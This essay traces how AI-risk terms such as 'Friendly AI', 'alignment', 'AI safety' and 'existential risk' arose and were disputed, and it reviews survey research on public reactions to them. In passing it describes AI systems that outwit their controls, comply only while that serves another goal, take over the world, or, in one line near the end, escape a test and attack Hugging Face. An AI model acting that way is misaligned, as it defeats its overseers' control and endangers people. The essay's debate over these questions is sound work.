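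Muehlhauser also thought that Yudkowsky had the wrong audience in mind. MIRI already had supporters who liked technology but lacked brilliant researchers. He thought a "whimsical home-brewed term" put such researchers off, especially when they also noticed an arrogant tone and little familiarity with related work. "AGI safety" would at least get them to listen, and MIRI could then explain why nobody could patch the problem afterwards. A poll persuaded him that even LessWrong readers saw better options than "Friendly AI".

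Some commenters thought "safety" was a different goal from Friendliness. A hostile machine in a sealed box may be safe without being Friendly. One wrote that the safest AGI would only automate work people already do, and that governments and the well-off would probably be content with that. He wanted an AI that could achieve far more for humanity than people could by themselves. Readers proposed many other names, including "benign", "humanist" and "human compatible" AGI, but nobody seems to have suggested "alignment".

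### Control or alignment?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used "the control problem", which covers both limiting what a powerful machine can do and shaping what it wants, so that it doesn't do harm. Engineers already had control problems, such as designing an autopilot to hold an aircraft at a steady height. Unlike an aircraft, a superintelligence might try to outwit whatever controls it, so the term could mislead readers who know it from engineering into expecting more of the same work.

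Stuart Russell, the textbook author, and MIRI both disliked the term "the control problem". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled years later, after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, that Russell had proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation in 2014, and that Russell and MIRI then began to use it in public. Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares skimmed this account and said it did not quite match his own memory, though it might be better than nothing.

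Documents from the time broadly support this account. Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote Russell's 2014 warning that a machine's objective may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". MIRI changed the wording in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014. It published the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The paper, by Soares and Fallenstein, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

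At this stage "aligned" meant much the same as "Friendly", and it raised a similar question about who should benefit. When Soares and Fallenstein reissued the agenda as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they added a footnote saying that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests". An AI that served people by mistreating animals would otherwise count as aligned.

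The term "Friendly AI" took several years to disappear. Late in 2014, MIRI opened a forum that did not yet have a name, and its first post, *Welcome!*, invited discussion of "technical Friendly AI research". *New forum for MIRI research* introduced it as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a name that contained neither "Friendly" nor "AI". Its successor launched as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

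One reader's comment on *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* is slight evidence that the change of language won people over. The reader had once found "friendly" and "unfriendly" so silly and anthropomorphic that the scenarios did not seem plausible. The reader was now taking the claims more seriously, partly because MIRI had become better at explaining them, but also because the reader had learned more about AI.

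"Alignment" avoids the problem with "Friendly", which can suggest that an AI has a pleasant character. However, an AI has to be aligned with something, and the word doesn't specify what. In 2014 MIRI chose "human interests", but other people could choose something else, and MIRI itself soon did.

### Aligned with whom?

In July 2016 MIRI released a second agenda and planned to spend about half its time on it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described its aim as finding principles that keep the behaviour of learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators".

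An operator's interests may be quite different from humanity's. An AI aligned with the interests of an advertising company would target cigarette advertisements as well as it could, whereas Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 that such a company's AI would refuse.

The 2016 agenda still addressed the larger aim. Taylor and colleagues divided the work into specifying the right objective and making systems that avoid disaster when the objective is slightly wrong, for example by avoiding large side effects. They noted that the two can overlap, since humans value being protected from programmers' mistakes. But an operator can still do a great deal of deliberate harm with a system that causes few accidents.

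Bensinger says that Russell and MIRI had also been using "Friendly AI" in different ways without noticing. Russell took it to mean giving machines good goals and a readiness to defer to people. MIRI meant anything that led to a good outcome, including confining the machine or limiting its abilities. This difference carried over to the new term. "Value alignment", the phrase Russell favoured, would exclude some methods that MIRI wanted alignment researchers to work on.

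Bensinger proposed separating three meanings that had grown up around the word:

- **Intent alignment** means that an AI tries to do what it thinks its user wants.
- **"Strawberry problem" alignment** means that an AI can safely carry out a few specific and extremely difficult tasks. The name comes from the test of producing two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without doing anything strange or disruptive along the way.
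- **Alignment in the style of coherent extrapolated volition**, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, means that an AI works out how to make the future go well for everyone and acts on it.

An AI that does its best to help a terrorist design a deadly virus has intent alignment but fails the third test. An AI that produces the two strawberries, harms nothing and then stops would pass the second test, but its makers still wouldn't know whether they could trust it with the future.

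MIRI became interested in the second kind because it no longer thought there would be time for the third. In Bensinger's telling, the rise of deep learning convinced its researchers that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to settle the details of extrapolated volition. They also concluded that the successful methods produced systems much harder to understand and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. On this view, the first AI should do only enough to stop other AIs from destroying the world. Even that limited task might require a machine able to prevent every other laboratory from building a dangerous AI, and such a machine could also be the most powerful weapon in the world.

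Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky did not want "alignment" to mean only serving the user. He feared that idealistic young researchers would then conclude that serious people make AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who hoped to make it good for the world should go elsewhere.

Roko's *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposes dropping the word "alignment" and splitting the subject in two. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean deciding which goals lead to the best outcomes. Roko compares treating them as one field to putting engine designers and satellite navigation programmers in a single department called "Gud Car Studies". In his informal Twitter polls, respondents split about evenly on which of the two "alignment" meant.

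Roko argues that the lack of a word for the choice of goals contributes to its neglect. On this account, nearly all technical work on alignment concerns aimability, where a researcher can improve a measurement and publish a paper, while the choice of goals may be left to people driven by ideology. This description of the field seems right, but the missing word may explain little of it. Yudkowsky already had a term for the choice of goals in 2001, "content", and still gave the subject low priority. Researchers would also have reasons to avoid the subject whatever it was called, because it is political and progress is hard to measure.

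### When alignment became a product feature

For several years after 2014, most AI researchers paid little attention to alignment under any name. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on the problem throughout, credits GPT-3 with changing this. OpenAI released the language model in 2020, having trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. Asking it to translate "apple" into French worked less well than giving it a list of translations that began with "strawberry" and "fraise" and ended with "apple", which GPT-3 would complete with "pomme".

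The model could evidently produce the French word, but it was hard to get it to do so on request. Alignment researchers had been trying to explain this difference between what a machine can do and what it tends to do. Techniques they had worked on helped turn models like GPT-3 into ChatGPT. According to the essay, a problem that many researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to AI.

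The meaning of "alignment" changed in the process, as researchers began to use it for getting language models to do what we want. That is not quite the same as giving them the goals we intend. A model can fail to do what we want simply because it lacks the skill. It can also follow our instructions only for as long as doing so serves some other goal.

"AI safety" had been moving in the opposite direction. *Alignment and safety part one*, by the same author, says that people worried about extinction adopted that name around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. The grouping caught on enough that some of them later had to coin "AI existential safety" for what they had originally meant. His 2021 doctoral thesis described "alignment" as the more specific term for work on existential risk. A few years later, a researcher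 told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

AI companies have not settled on one meaning of "alignment" either. In everyday product work, a model is aligned if it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. But in his 2025 essay on the singularity, Altman called for AI that pursues what people collectively want over the long term, which is closer to Yudkowsky's old ambition. Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social-media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling. The company that runs the feed may want that, so the feed could count as aligned by the standard of MIRI's 2016 agenda.

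When a company says its model is aligned, there is also the question of how it knows. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this "the assurance problem" and says it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train a model by trial and error, rewarding it much as an owner gives a dog treats, rather than writing goals into it. They then have to judge from its behaviour what it has learned. In practice, the essay argues, "aligned" means that the model seems to its developers to be aligned. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary distinguished an AI designed to be Friendly from one that really is Friendly, but "aligned" is now commonly used for both.

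The same essay objects to using "solve alignment" to mean "prevent catastrophe". AI systems could faithfully serve companies that care about profit, or a small group planning a coup, and the future could still go very badly for everyone else.

### From "safety" to "security"

One reader in the 2014 discussion recommended "secure AI", partly because talk of security often gets organisations with money "to start reaching for their wallets". Others objected that the word suggests protection against hackers or intruders. One wrote that a "secure facility" keeps outsiders out but "may well contain nuclear bombs".

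Eleven years later, in February 2025, Britain made a similar change when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The government said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not address bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the centre's work still included testing models for threats to national security.

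*Alignment and safety part one*, whose author was a founding research director at the British institute, attributes the wider retreat from "safety" to politics. It says that the Trump administration and technology companies associated the word with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction as well. Early safety work on language models made the association easier because much of it dealt with racial and gender bias. Yudkowsky had predicted that "safety" would sound like an excuse for endless demands on technology, but not that it would be associated with "wokeness".

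"Security" brings back a problem that he did foresee, because it suggests an enemy. The word fits better when a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon than when a model does harm because its makers gave it the wrong goal. Even so, the British institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in July 2025, five months after it changed its name.

A few people still prefer the original term, "friendliness". One reader of *Alignment and safety part one* wrote that it remained the best term because it means a disposition and a conscious choice to be kind. The reader argued that an ant need not care how well a vastly superior mind is aligned with its goals, as long as that mind is friendly to ants, and that an ant would be deluded to believe in a "safe human".

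## What "existential risk" assumes, and the dispute over it

"Friendly AI" lost favour largely because of how it sounded. The dispute over "existential risk" is more about Bostrom's definition, above all the word "potential". Several of the critics work in the field.

### A view of what humanity is for

If people lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance, Bostrom's 2002 definition would count this as an existential disaster, because they would never become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that the definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they expect many people to find that odd.

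Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), so the criticism came from inside two of the field's main centres. They trace Bostrom's definition to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, no matter who has it or when they live, and strong longtermism can give the far future priority over people alive today. Together, these beliefs imply that humanity's main task is to survive until it can fill space with huge numbers of very happy posthumans.

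Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who answered were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object that a field concerned with everybody's future has built a small minority's hopes into its basic term.

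Defenders can reply that later definitions leave open what counts as humanity's "potential". *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that Ord's version refers to humanity's potential to bring about or protect "whatever turns out to be of value", which may include the welfare of other beings. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe, then take its time deciding what to do with the future in a "Long Reflection". Humanity can have good reason to protect its future before deciding how to use it, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life still has good reason to stay alive and out of prison.

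Cremer and Kemp think this gets the order wrong. Until people know what humanity's potential is, they cannot tell which events would destroy it, or when they are safe enough to start reflecting. They grant that an asteroid strike would remove options that almost everyone values. But they say Ord also counts a permanent return to life without farming as destroying that potential, and somebody who cares most about freedom or virtue may not see why. Torres had gone further in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), imagining an anarchist who believes that life will reach its full potential only when people go back to hunting and gathering, a belief that no fact about the world would disprove.

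Cremer and Kemp even prefer Bostrom's wording to Ord's in one respect, because readers can see the transhumanism in it and allow for it. When an author uses an open-ended word like "potential", readers may not notice the values behind it.

The open definition does deal with the billion quiet years, since they count as a catastrophe only if the future that people gave up would have been far better, which anyone can deny. If people can still change their minds, they have not lost their potential. But a researcher who has to list existential risks must judge whether the lost future would have been better, except perhaps in the case of extinction. Even there, Bostrom noted an "implicit assumption" that being alive is not worse than not existing. Greaves observes that some people would welcome human extinction because of what humans do to other animals, and that they might still want a word for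 a permanent world tyranny.

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject, with scientists studying how likely a global catastrophe or human extinction is, and others debating how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth protecting. The field has moved some way from its transhumanist origins. Beard (2023) writes in *Afterword* that newer researchers pay attention to global injustice as well as utilitarian efficiency. The definition of existential risk has changed less. In May 2021, Cremer and Kemp found that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations combined, while one of the few alternative frameworks, published in 2018, had 24.

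### What falls below the bar

Torres wanted to repair the definition and tested two versions of it against awkward cases. The first version defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction. But over millions of years, people might evolve into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, although nothing bad had happened.

Suppose we define an existential risk as a threat to intelligent life from Earth or to its potential. In Torres's example, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, kill every human, and go on to settle the galaxy and live happily. Under this definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, because intelligent life has survived and flourished. Bostrom could answer that this is a "shriek", one of his categories of existential risk, since he had described a very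 similar future shaped by one uploaded mind. But in Torres's example the copies achieve everything transhumanists hope for, so little of the potential is left unfulfilled.

Torres suggested defining the group at risk as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This gives the right answer in both cases, but it builds our values into the definition, and people who disagreed about "potential" will also disagree about whom to care about.

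Torres also found a flaw in the expanded grid, which ranked the scope of a harm as personal, local, global or "transgenerational". The first three categories describe space, but the last describes time. A mutation that a person passes on to children affects one individual now and perhaps many descendants later, so it is both personal and transgenerational. Ageing kills people everywhere, but the population survives. Torres proposes to fix the grid by measuring space and time separately and calling a risk existential only if it is global, transgenerational and terminal, though this doesn't settle any of the moral questions.

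In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue that the grid sets the bar for existential risk so high that it demotes genocides and other historical atrocities to lesser harms.

Both sides can cite Bostrom's 2002 paper. He classed genocide as "terminal", the same intensity he gave existential risks, and noted that several American Indian nations had suffered it. In his grid, genocide differs from the end of humanity only in the number of people destroyed. He also wrote that calling a global risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious".

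Bostrom had called the world wars and the worst epidemics "mere ripples" and said they had not "significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". That is a claim about history and does not follow from the definition of existential risk. It fits the Second World War especially poorly, because that war led to the Manhattan Project, whose first test Bostrom himself counted as the first man-made existential risk.

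Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody knows whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course, when economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. Without that knowledge, existential disasters cannot be neatly separated from merely global ones. Ord's answer is to treat lesser catastrophes as "risk factors" that can make an existential one more likely, and to spend some money on them for that reason.

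Classifying some risks as existential does not in itself rank them above others, just as doctors can separate fatal diseases from the rest without neglecting broken legs. The ranking comes from Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster, because under that rule anything that does not affect this chance does not count.

### Must the loss be drastic?

MacAskill and Assadi attack the same line although they share Bostrom's concern for the far future. Since an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why only "drastic" losses of potential should count. The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let p be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and v the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The action changes these to p′ and v′, so its overall gain is

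(p′ − p) · v + p′ · (v′ − v)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. The world government that prevents bioterrorism raises p from 0.99 to 1 and lowers v from 100 to 95. The first term is then 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5. The net result is a loss of 4, but maxipok counts only the first term, which is a gain of 1.

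Ignoring the second term would do little harm if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost perfect. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". Besides Bostrom's idea that good civilisations gradually approach the best course, they consider two ways to defend it. The first is that value has an upper limit, and any decent civilisation that survives will come close to it. They reply that suffering seems to have no matching limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. The second is that the best use of matter and energy is perhaps a thousand times better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. Any future that misses the best use would then be worth almost nothing by comparison.

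They are unsure whether that is true, but think Dichotomy could fail even if it is, because different groups may divide space between them. If half the settlers put their resources to the best use, the future will have about half its possible value. Raising their share to 51 per cent would be an enormous improvement, even though it would not prevent a catastrophe.

Readers of *Against Maxipok* offered two good replies. The first was that Bostrom proposed maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be less useful than another rule but cannot be false. To replace it, critics need to show how people can find better actions in practice, not just that such actions exist. The second was that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

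MacAskill had agreed with a similar framing in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). A participant suggested that more people would join an effort to prevent extinction than one to steer the far future, which makes the first easier and leaves the second more neglected. But this wider support is mainly for preventing extinction. Governments that could agree to do that might still disagree about whether a world without posthumans had lost its potential.

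### Does the category justify force?

Bostrom made a case for using force against a country that refuses to control a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. His case depends on strong assumptions: that persuasion has failed, that a strike would work, and that doing nothing would "with high probability lead to existential catastrophe". He also required that the force be no greater than necessary.

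Under these assumptions, everyone now alive would probably die. Most people who accept killing in self-defence would allow a strike in that case, even if they cared nothing for posthumanity or for people born a million years from now. The example is therefore persuasive mainly because of the added assumptions.

Classing a danger as an existential risk does give a reason not to wait, because, as Bostrom argues, nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error. If he is right, governments lose one of the usual ways to find out that a fear is mistaken before they act on it.

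Existential risks also include outcomes that kill nobody. In one of Bostrom's "crunches", a religious or ecological movement takes power and permanently stops technological progress. If existential risk alone justified preemptive force, it would justify attacking that movement. Bostrom did not say this, and his example of preemption does not support it, because the danger there is that everyone dies. But a government that used "existential" as its test for emergency measures could easily reach that conclusion.

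Bostrom calculated in 2013 that, counting future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. By that calculation, a war that killed fifty million people would be justified if it achieved this reduction, unless some rule against killing forbade it. Bostrom left room for such a rule, since he never presented maxipok as the whole of morality.

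Cremer and Kemp worry more about how rulers would use the idea than about its logical implications. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. They add that the danger of nuclear war gave American presidents the power to launch an attack on their own authority and made the military much more secretive.

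Cremer and Kemp object especially to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in which Bostrom considers what might save civilisation if some future invention made it easy to destroy. In one scheme, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" who see something suspicious can send police or drones. Bostrom's case was hypothetical, but they reply that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk. They do not accuse most people who share his outlook of wanting such a system, but they add that Marx did not intend Stalin's dictatorship either.

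They would rather stop dangerous technologies from being developed, and point to the 1976 convention against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. This is a fair answer to people who think bans never work, but it does not fully answer Bostrom, whose example has most countries agreeing to strict controls and one refusing. Supporters of a ban would also have to decide what to do about a country that refused.

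### Extinction, or something wider?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Cremer and Kemp note that the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of human extinction, although Ord's figure also covers permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Journalists' use of "existential risk" to mean human extinction was partly excusable, because specialists also used the term this way. Torres found in 2015 that CSER's website defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". By Bostrom's definition, however, a species can survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes over the world but conserves some humans, as humans conserve giant pandas.

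Greaves suggests that the word "existential" can be defended for such cases because they threaten the existence of a flourishing future for humanity. This makes the term consistent, but few people who hear "existential risk" on the radio will infer this meaning.

Speakers can avoid the problem by naming the outcome they have in mind, such as human extinction, an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship. Listeners can then judge for themselves how bad it would be. Cremer and Kemp recommend treating extinction risk as a separate subject, partly because people with very different values can agree to prevent it. But researchers then lose the category Bostrom wanted for comparing extinction with other permanent losses. Someone who worries only about extinction might overlook a future in which an AI keeps humans alive in captivity, as humans keep pandas.

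"Extinction risk" is not perfectly clear either. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that people who discuss human extinction disagree about what "humanity" means, and that the answer depends partly on what they value about humans. If everyone gradually replaced their brain with a computer, some people would say that humanity had died out and others that it had survived in a new form. But a virus that killed everyone would clearly cause extinction, so the plainer term works for most of the dangers people have in mind.

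### Collapse by accumulation

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that most discussion of AI has followed this pattern, with a superintelligence that suddenly kills or disempowers everyone. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" one alongside it, in which AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

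Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have arrived. Fabricated evidence is so common that rational public debate is hardly possible. Criminals take over household devices such as refrigerators and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens more closely, and people become afraid to speak freely.

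The danger lies in how these harms interact, so none of them would have to end civilisation alone. For example, a government that nobody believes will have trouble organising help after an attack on the power grid, and its failure will give people another reason not to believe it. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that seem trivial individually add up to a significant total.

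Bostrom's definition allows for gradual catastrophes. In his 2002 paper, only bangs are "relatively sudden", while whimpers develop "gradually but irrevocably". An irreversible collapse after decades of decay would be a crunch. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore fits Bostrom's definition well, and mainly challenges Ord's description of existential risk and the usual stories about AI.

Those stories affect what researchers look for. Cremer and Kemp think it is naive to ask whether climate change, for instance, "is" an existential risk, and would instead ask how much it adds to the overall danger. They give the example of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which might seem fairly safe when considered alone. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures would rise quickly when the survivors were least able to cope. A researcher who studied the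 spraying and the war separately could easily miss this.

The accumulative hypothesis depends on damage building up faster than societies repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and does not try to locate the critical thresholds. Governments, companies and voters would have to keep failing in several areas for many years, and the collapse would then have to be permanent. Permanence is a demanding condition, since Europe recovered from the Black Death. The decisive hypothesis, however, requires a machine both able and inclined to take over the world, while several of the harms in Kasirzadeh's story require only a more severe version of what AI already does.

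### The counter-name "TESCREAL"

Torres, who had tried to improve the definition of existential risk in 2015, later became one of the best-known opponents of the movements behind the concept. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL as a collective name for these movements, and the journal *First Monday* published their paper the following year. According to *TESCREAL*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that humanity will spread through space and remake it, and the rationalists are the community around LessWrong.

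The paper introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* examines why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. It traces much of the motive to a set of ideals with roots in Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. On this view, the hope of utopia and the fear of existential risk come from the same people and tradition.

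The history of the vocabulary supports part of the critics' argument. Extropians, transhumanists and singularitarians shared mailing lists, and effective altruists later paid for much of the research. The link with eugenics also has a basis in the early writing. Bostrom's 2002 list of crunches includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity will become less intelligent because brighter people have fewer children. He thought this was unlikely to matter, since IQ scores had been rising and other changes would come long before evolution had much effect.

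In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. One reason for doubt is that it is supposed to explain people's views on AI, but knowing that someone belongs to one of the seven movements doesn't tell us whether they would speed AI up, ban it or ignore it. Yudkowsky has campaigned to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Altman runs a company that is trying to build it. Many effective altruists have given their money to buy mosquito nets.

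Cremer and Kemp faced a similar objection to their term "techno-utopian approach", because few authors accept every part of it. They answered that it was an ideal type, like capitalism, which people can discuss although no two capitalist countries are the same. That answer works better for their term than for "TESCREAL", because they name three beliefs and show where each enters the definition of existential risk, so a reader can check the connection. "TESCREAL" stands for seven movements, and a critic who uses it still has to show which of those movements' beliefs a particular person holds.

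Even an accurate history of these ideas would not settle how serious the dangers are. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Torres remarked that Friendly AI would be a pointless project if it did not matter whether our successors killed us. Torres later turned against the movement that produced the term, but that does not affect whether the remark is true.

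## How the public and lawmakers respond to these words

In 2014 Muehlhauser and his readers had to guess how strangers would interpret "AGI safety" or "Friendly AI". Survey researchers have since tested several of the field's names and messages on the public. Lawmakers have had to choose words that a court can apply.

### A term alone and a term explained

*Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (November 2024), by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and funders, reports three pilot studies. In one, American adults were randomly assigned to see only names, such as "existential risk reduction" or "longtermism" (690 people), only descriptions (696), or both (710). They rated how much they liked or disliked what they saw on a seven-point scale.

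Most names did worse alone than with a description. More people gave a neutral answer to the bare names, probably because they did not know what the words meant, but they did not particularly dislike them. "Effective giving" needs no explanation and did about as well without one. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind it. "Existential security", meaning a state of lasting low danger, did rather poorly, and "longtermism" did very poorly.

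The researchers described both "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" as a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies "that place civilization at risk". People were more positive about both names when they saw this description, but "longtermism" did badly however the researchers presented it. Part of the trouble with "existential risk" therefore seems to be unfamiliarity, which an explanation can remedy. But the description didn't mention that "existential risk", Bostrom's term, differs from the other in also covering permanent losses that people survive, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the public likes his concept.

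In an earlier Rethink Priorities test, as summarised in 2022, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". People could apparently like much of the idea without liking the term, since one of the best-liked messages in the same test was about preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future.

In the third of the 2024 studies, about 1,200 British adults rated names together with descriptions. "AI safety" averaged 6.00 out of 7, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75, which is still above the middle of the scale. A randomly chosen respondent had about a 78 per cent chance of rating "AI safety" above "longtermism", but only about a 51 per cent chance of rating it above "global catastrophic risk reduction".

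This sample of the British public liked "AI safety" as much as any other term tested, though Yudkowsky may have been right that "safety" would put off MIRI's supporters. Three months later, the British government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

Rethink Priorities also tested what happens when a description mentions extinction. About 1,400 Americans read short descriptions of eight causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial version. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less, though the large differences were for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. The pandemic versions showed no apparent difference, although the controversial one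 mentioned "the destruction of humanity". The researchers suggest that Covid-19 had made such talk seem less alarmist. If so, people's reaction to a mention of extinction depends on whether they find the threat believable.

When forecasters on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, tried to predict these results, they got only two of six comparisons right. They correctly expected "global catastrophic risk reduction" to beat "existential security", and "existential risk reduction" to beat "longtermism", but wrongly expected British respondents to prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction". Six questions are too few to judge forecasters by, especially since Rethink Priorities chose them after seeing the results. The errors are still a reason to be wary of intuition about names, which most of the earlier arguments relied on.

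The studies measured how much people liked each item, which is an odd way to assess attitudes to a field that deals with nuclear war. Respondents also rated several items in one sitting, so "longtermism" may have scored lower because it appeared beside more concrete causes. Rethink Priorities warned readers not to change their minds much until larger studies had repeated the findings.

### Which messages would make people act?

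In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked people about taking action rather than about what they liked. They were looking for an effective campaign, since two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI. The others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

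They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

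Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst of the six themes for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice can rank messages but cannot show whether any of them works. One theme would still rank last if all 18 messages would prompt people to contact their representatives, or if none would. The survey also did not track what respondents did afterwards.

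Three messages are a small sample of a whole theme. One mental-health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real, scored so poorly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have averaged zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Three different messages about existential risk might also have produced a different result.

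Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The survey did not test these reasons, and the first does not fit the results well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Focus group participants who worried about children also kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Unfamiliarity seems the better explanation, because nobody has lived through an AI takeover, while a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

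Many people are concerned despite the low score. The same paper notes that in various polls about 60 per cent of people say they are worried about losing control of AI. In the foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Levels of concern about the three issues are similar when people can select as many as they like, and differ only when people have to choose between them.

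The foundation's strategy is to campaign on jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the gravest risks. The claim that such rules would reduce those risks needs separate evidence, because a law that keeps children away from companion chatbots may do nothing about an AI that escapes from its developer. Opinion may also have changed since the survey, which took place nine months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

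### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Other critics fear that messages about extinction attract so much attention that they distract from present problems. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, also considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

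Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk distract ordinary readers from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

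Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. The later experiments also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. If existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower than the control group did.

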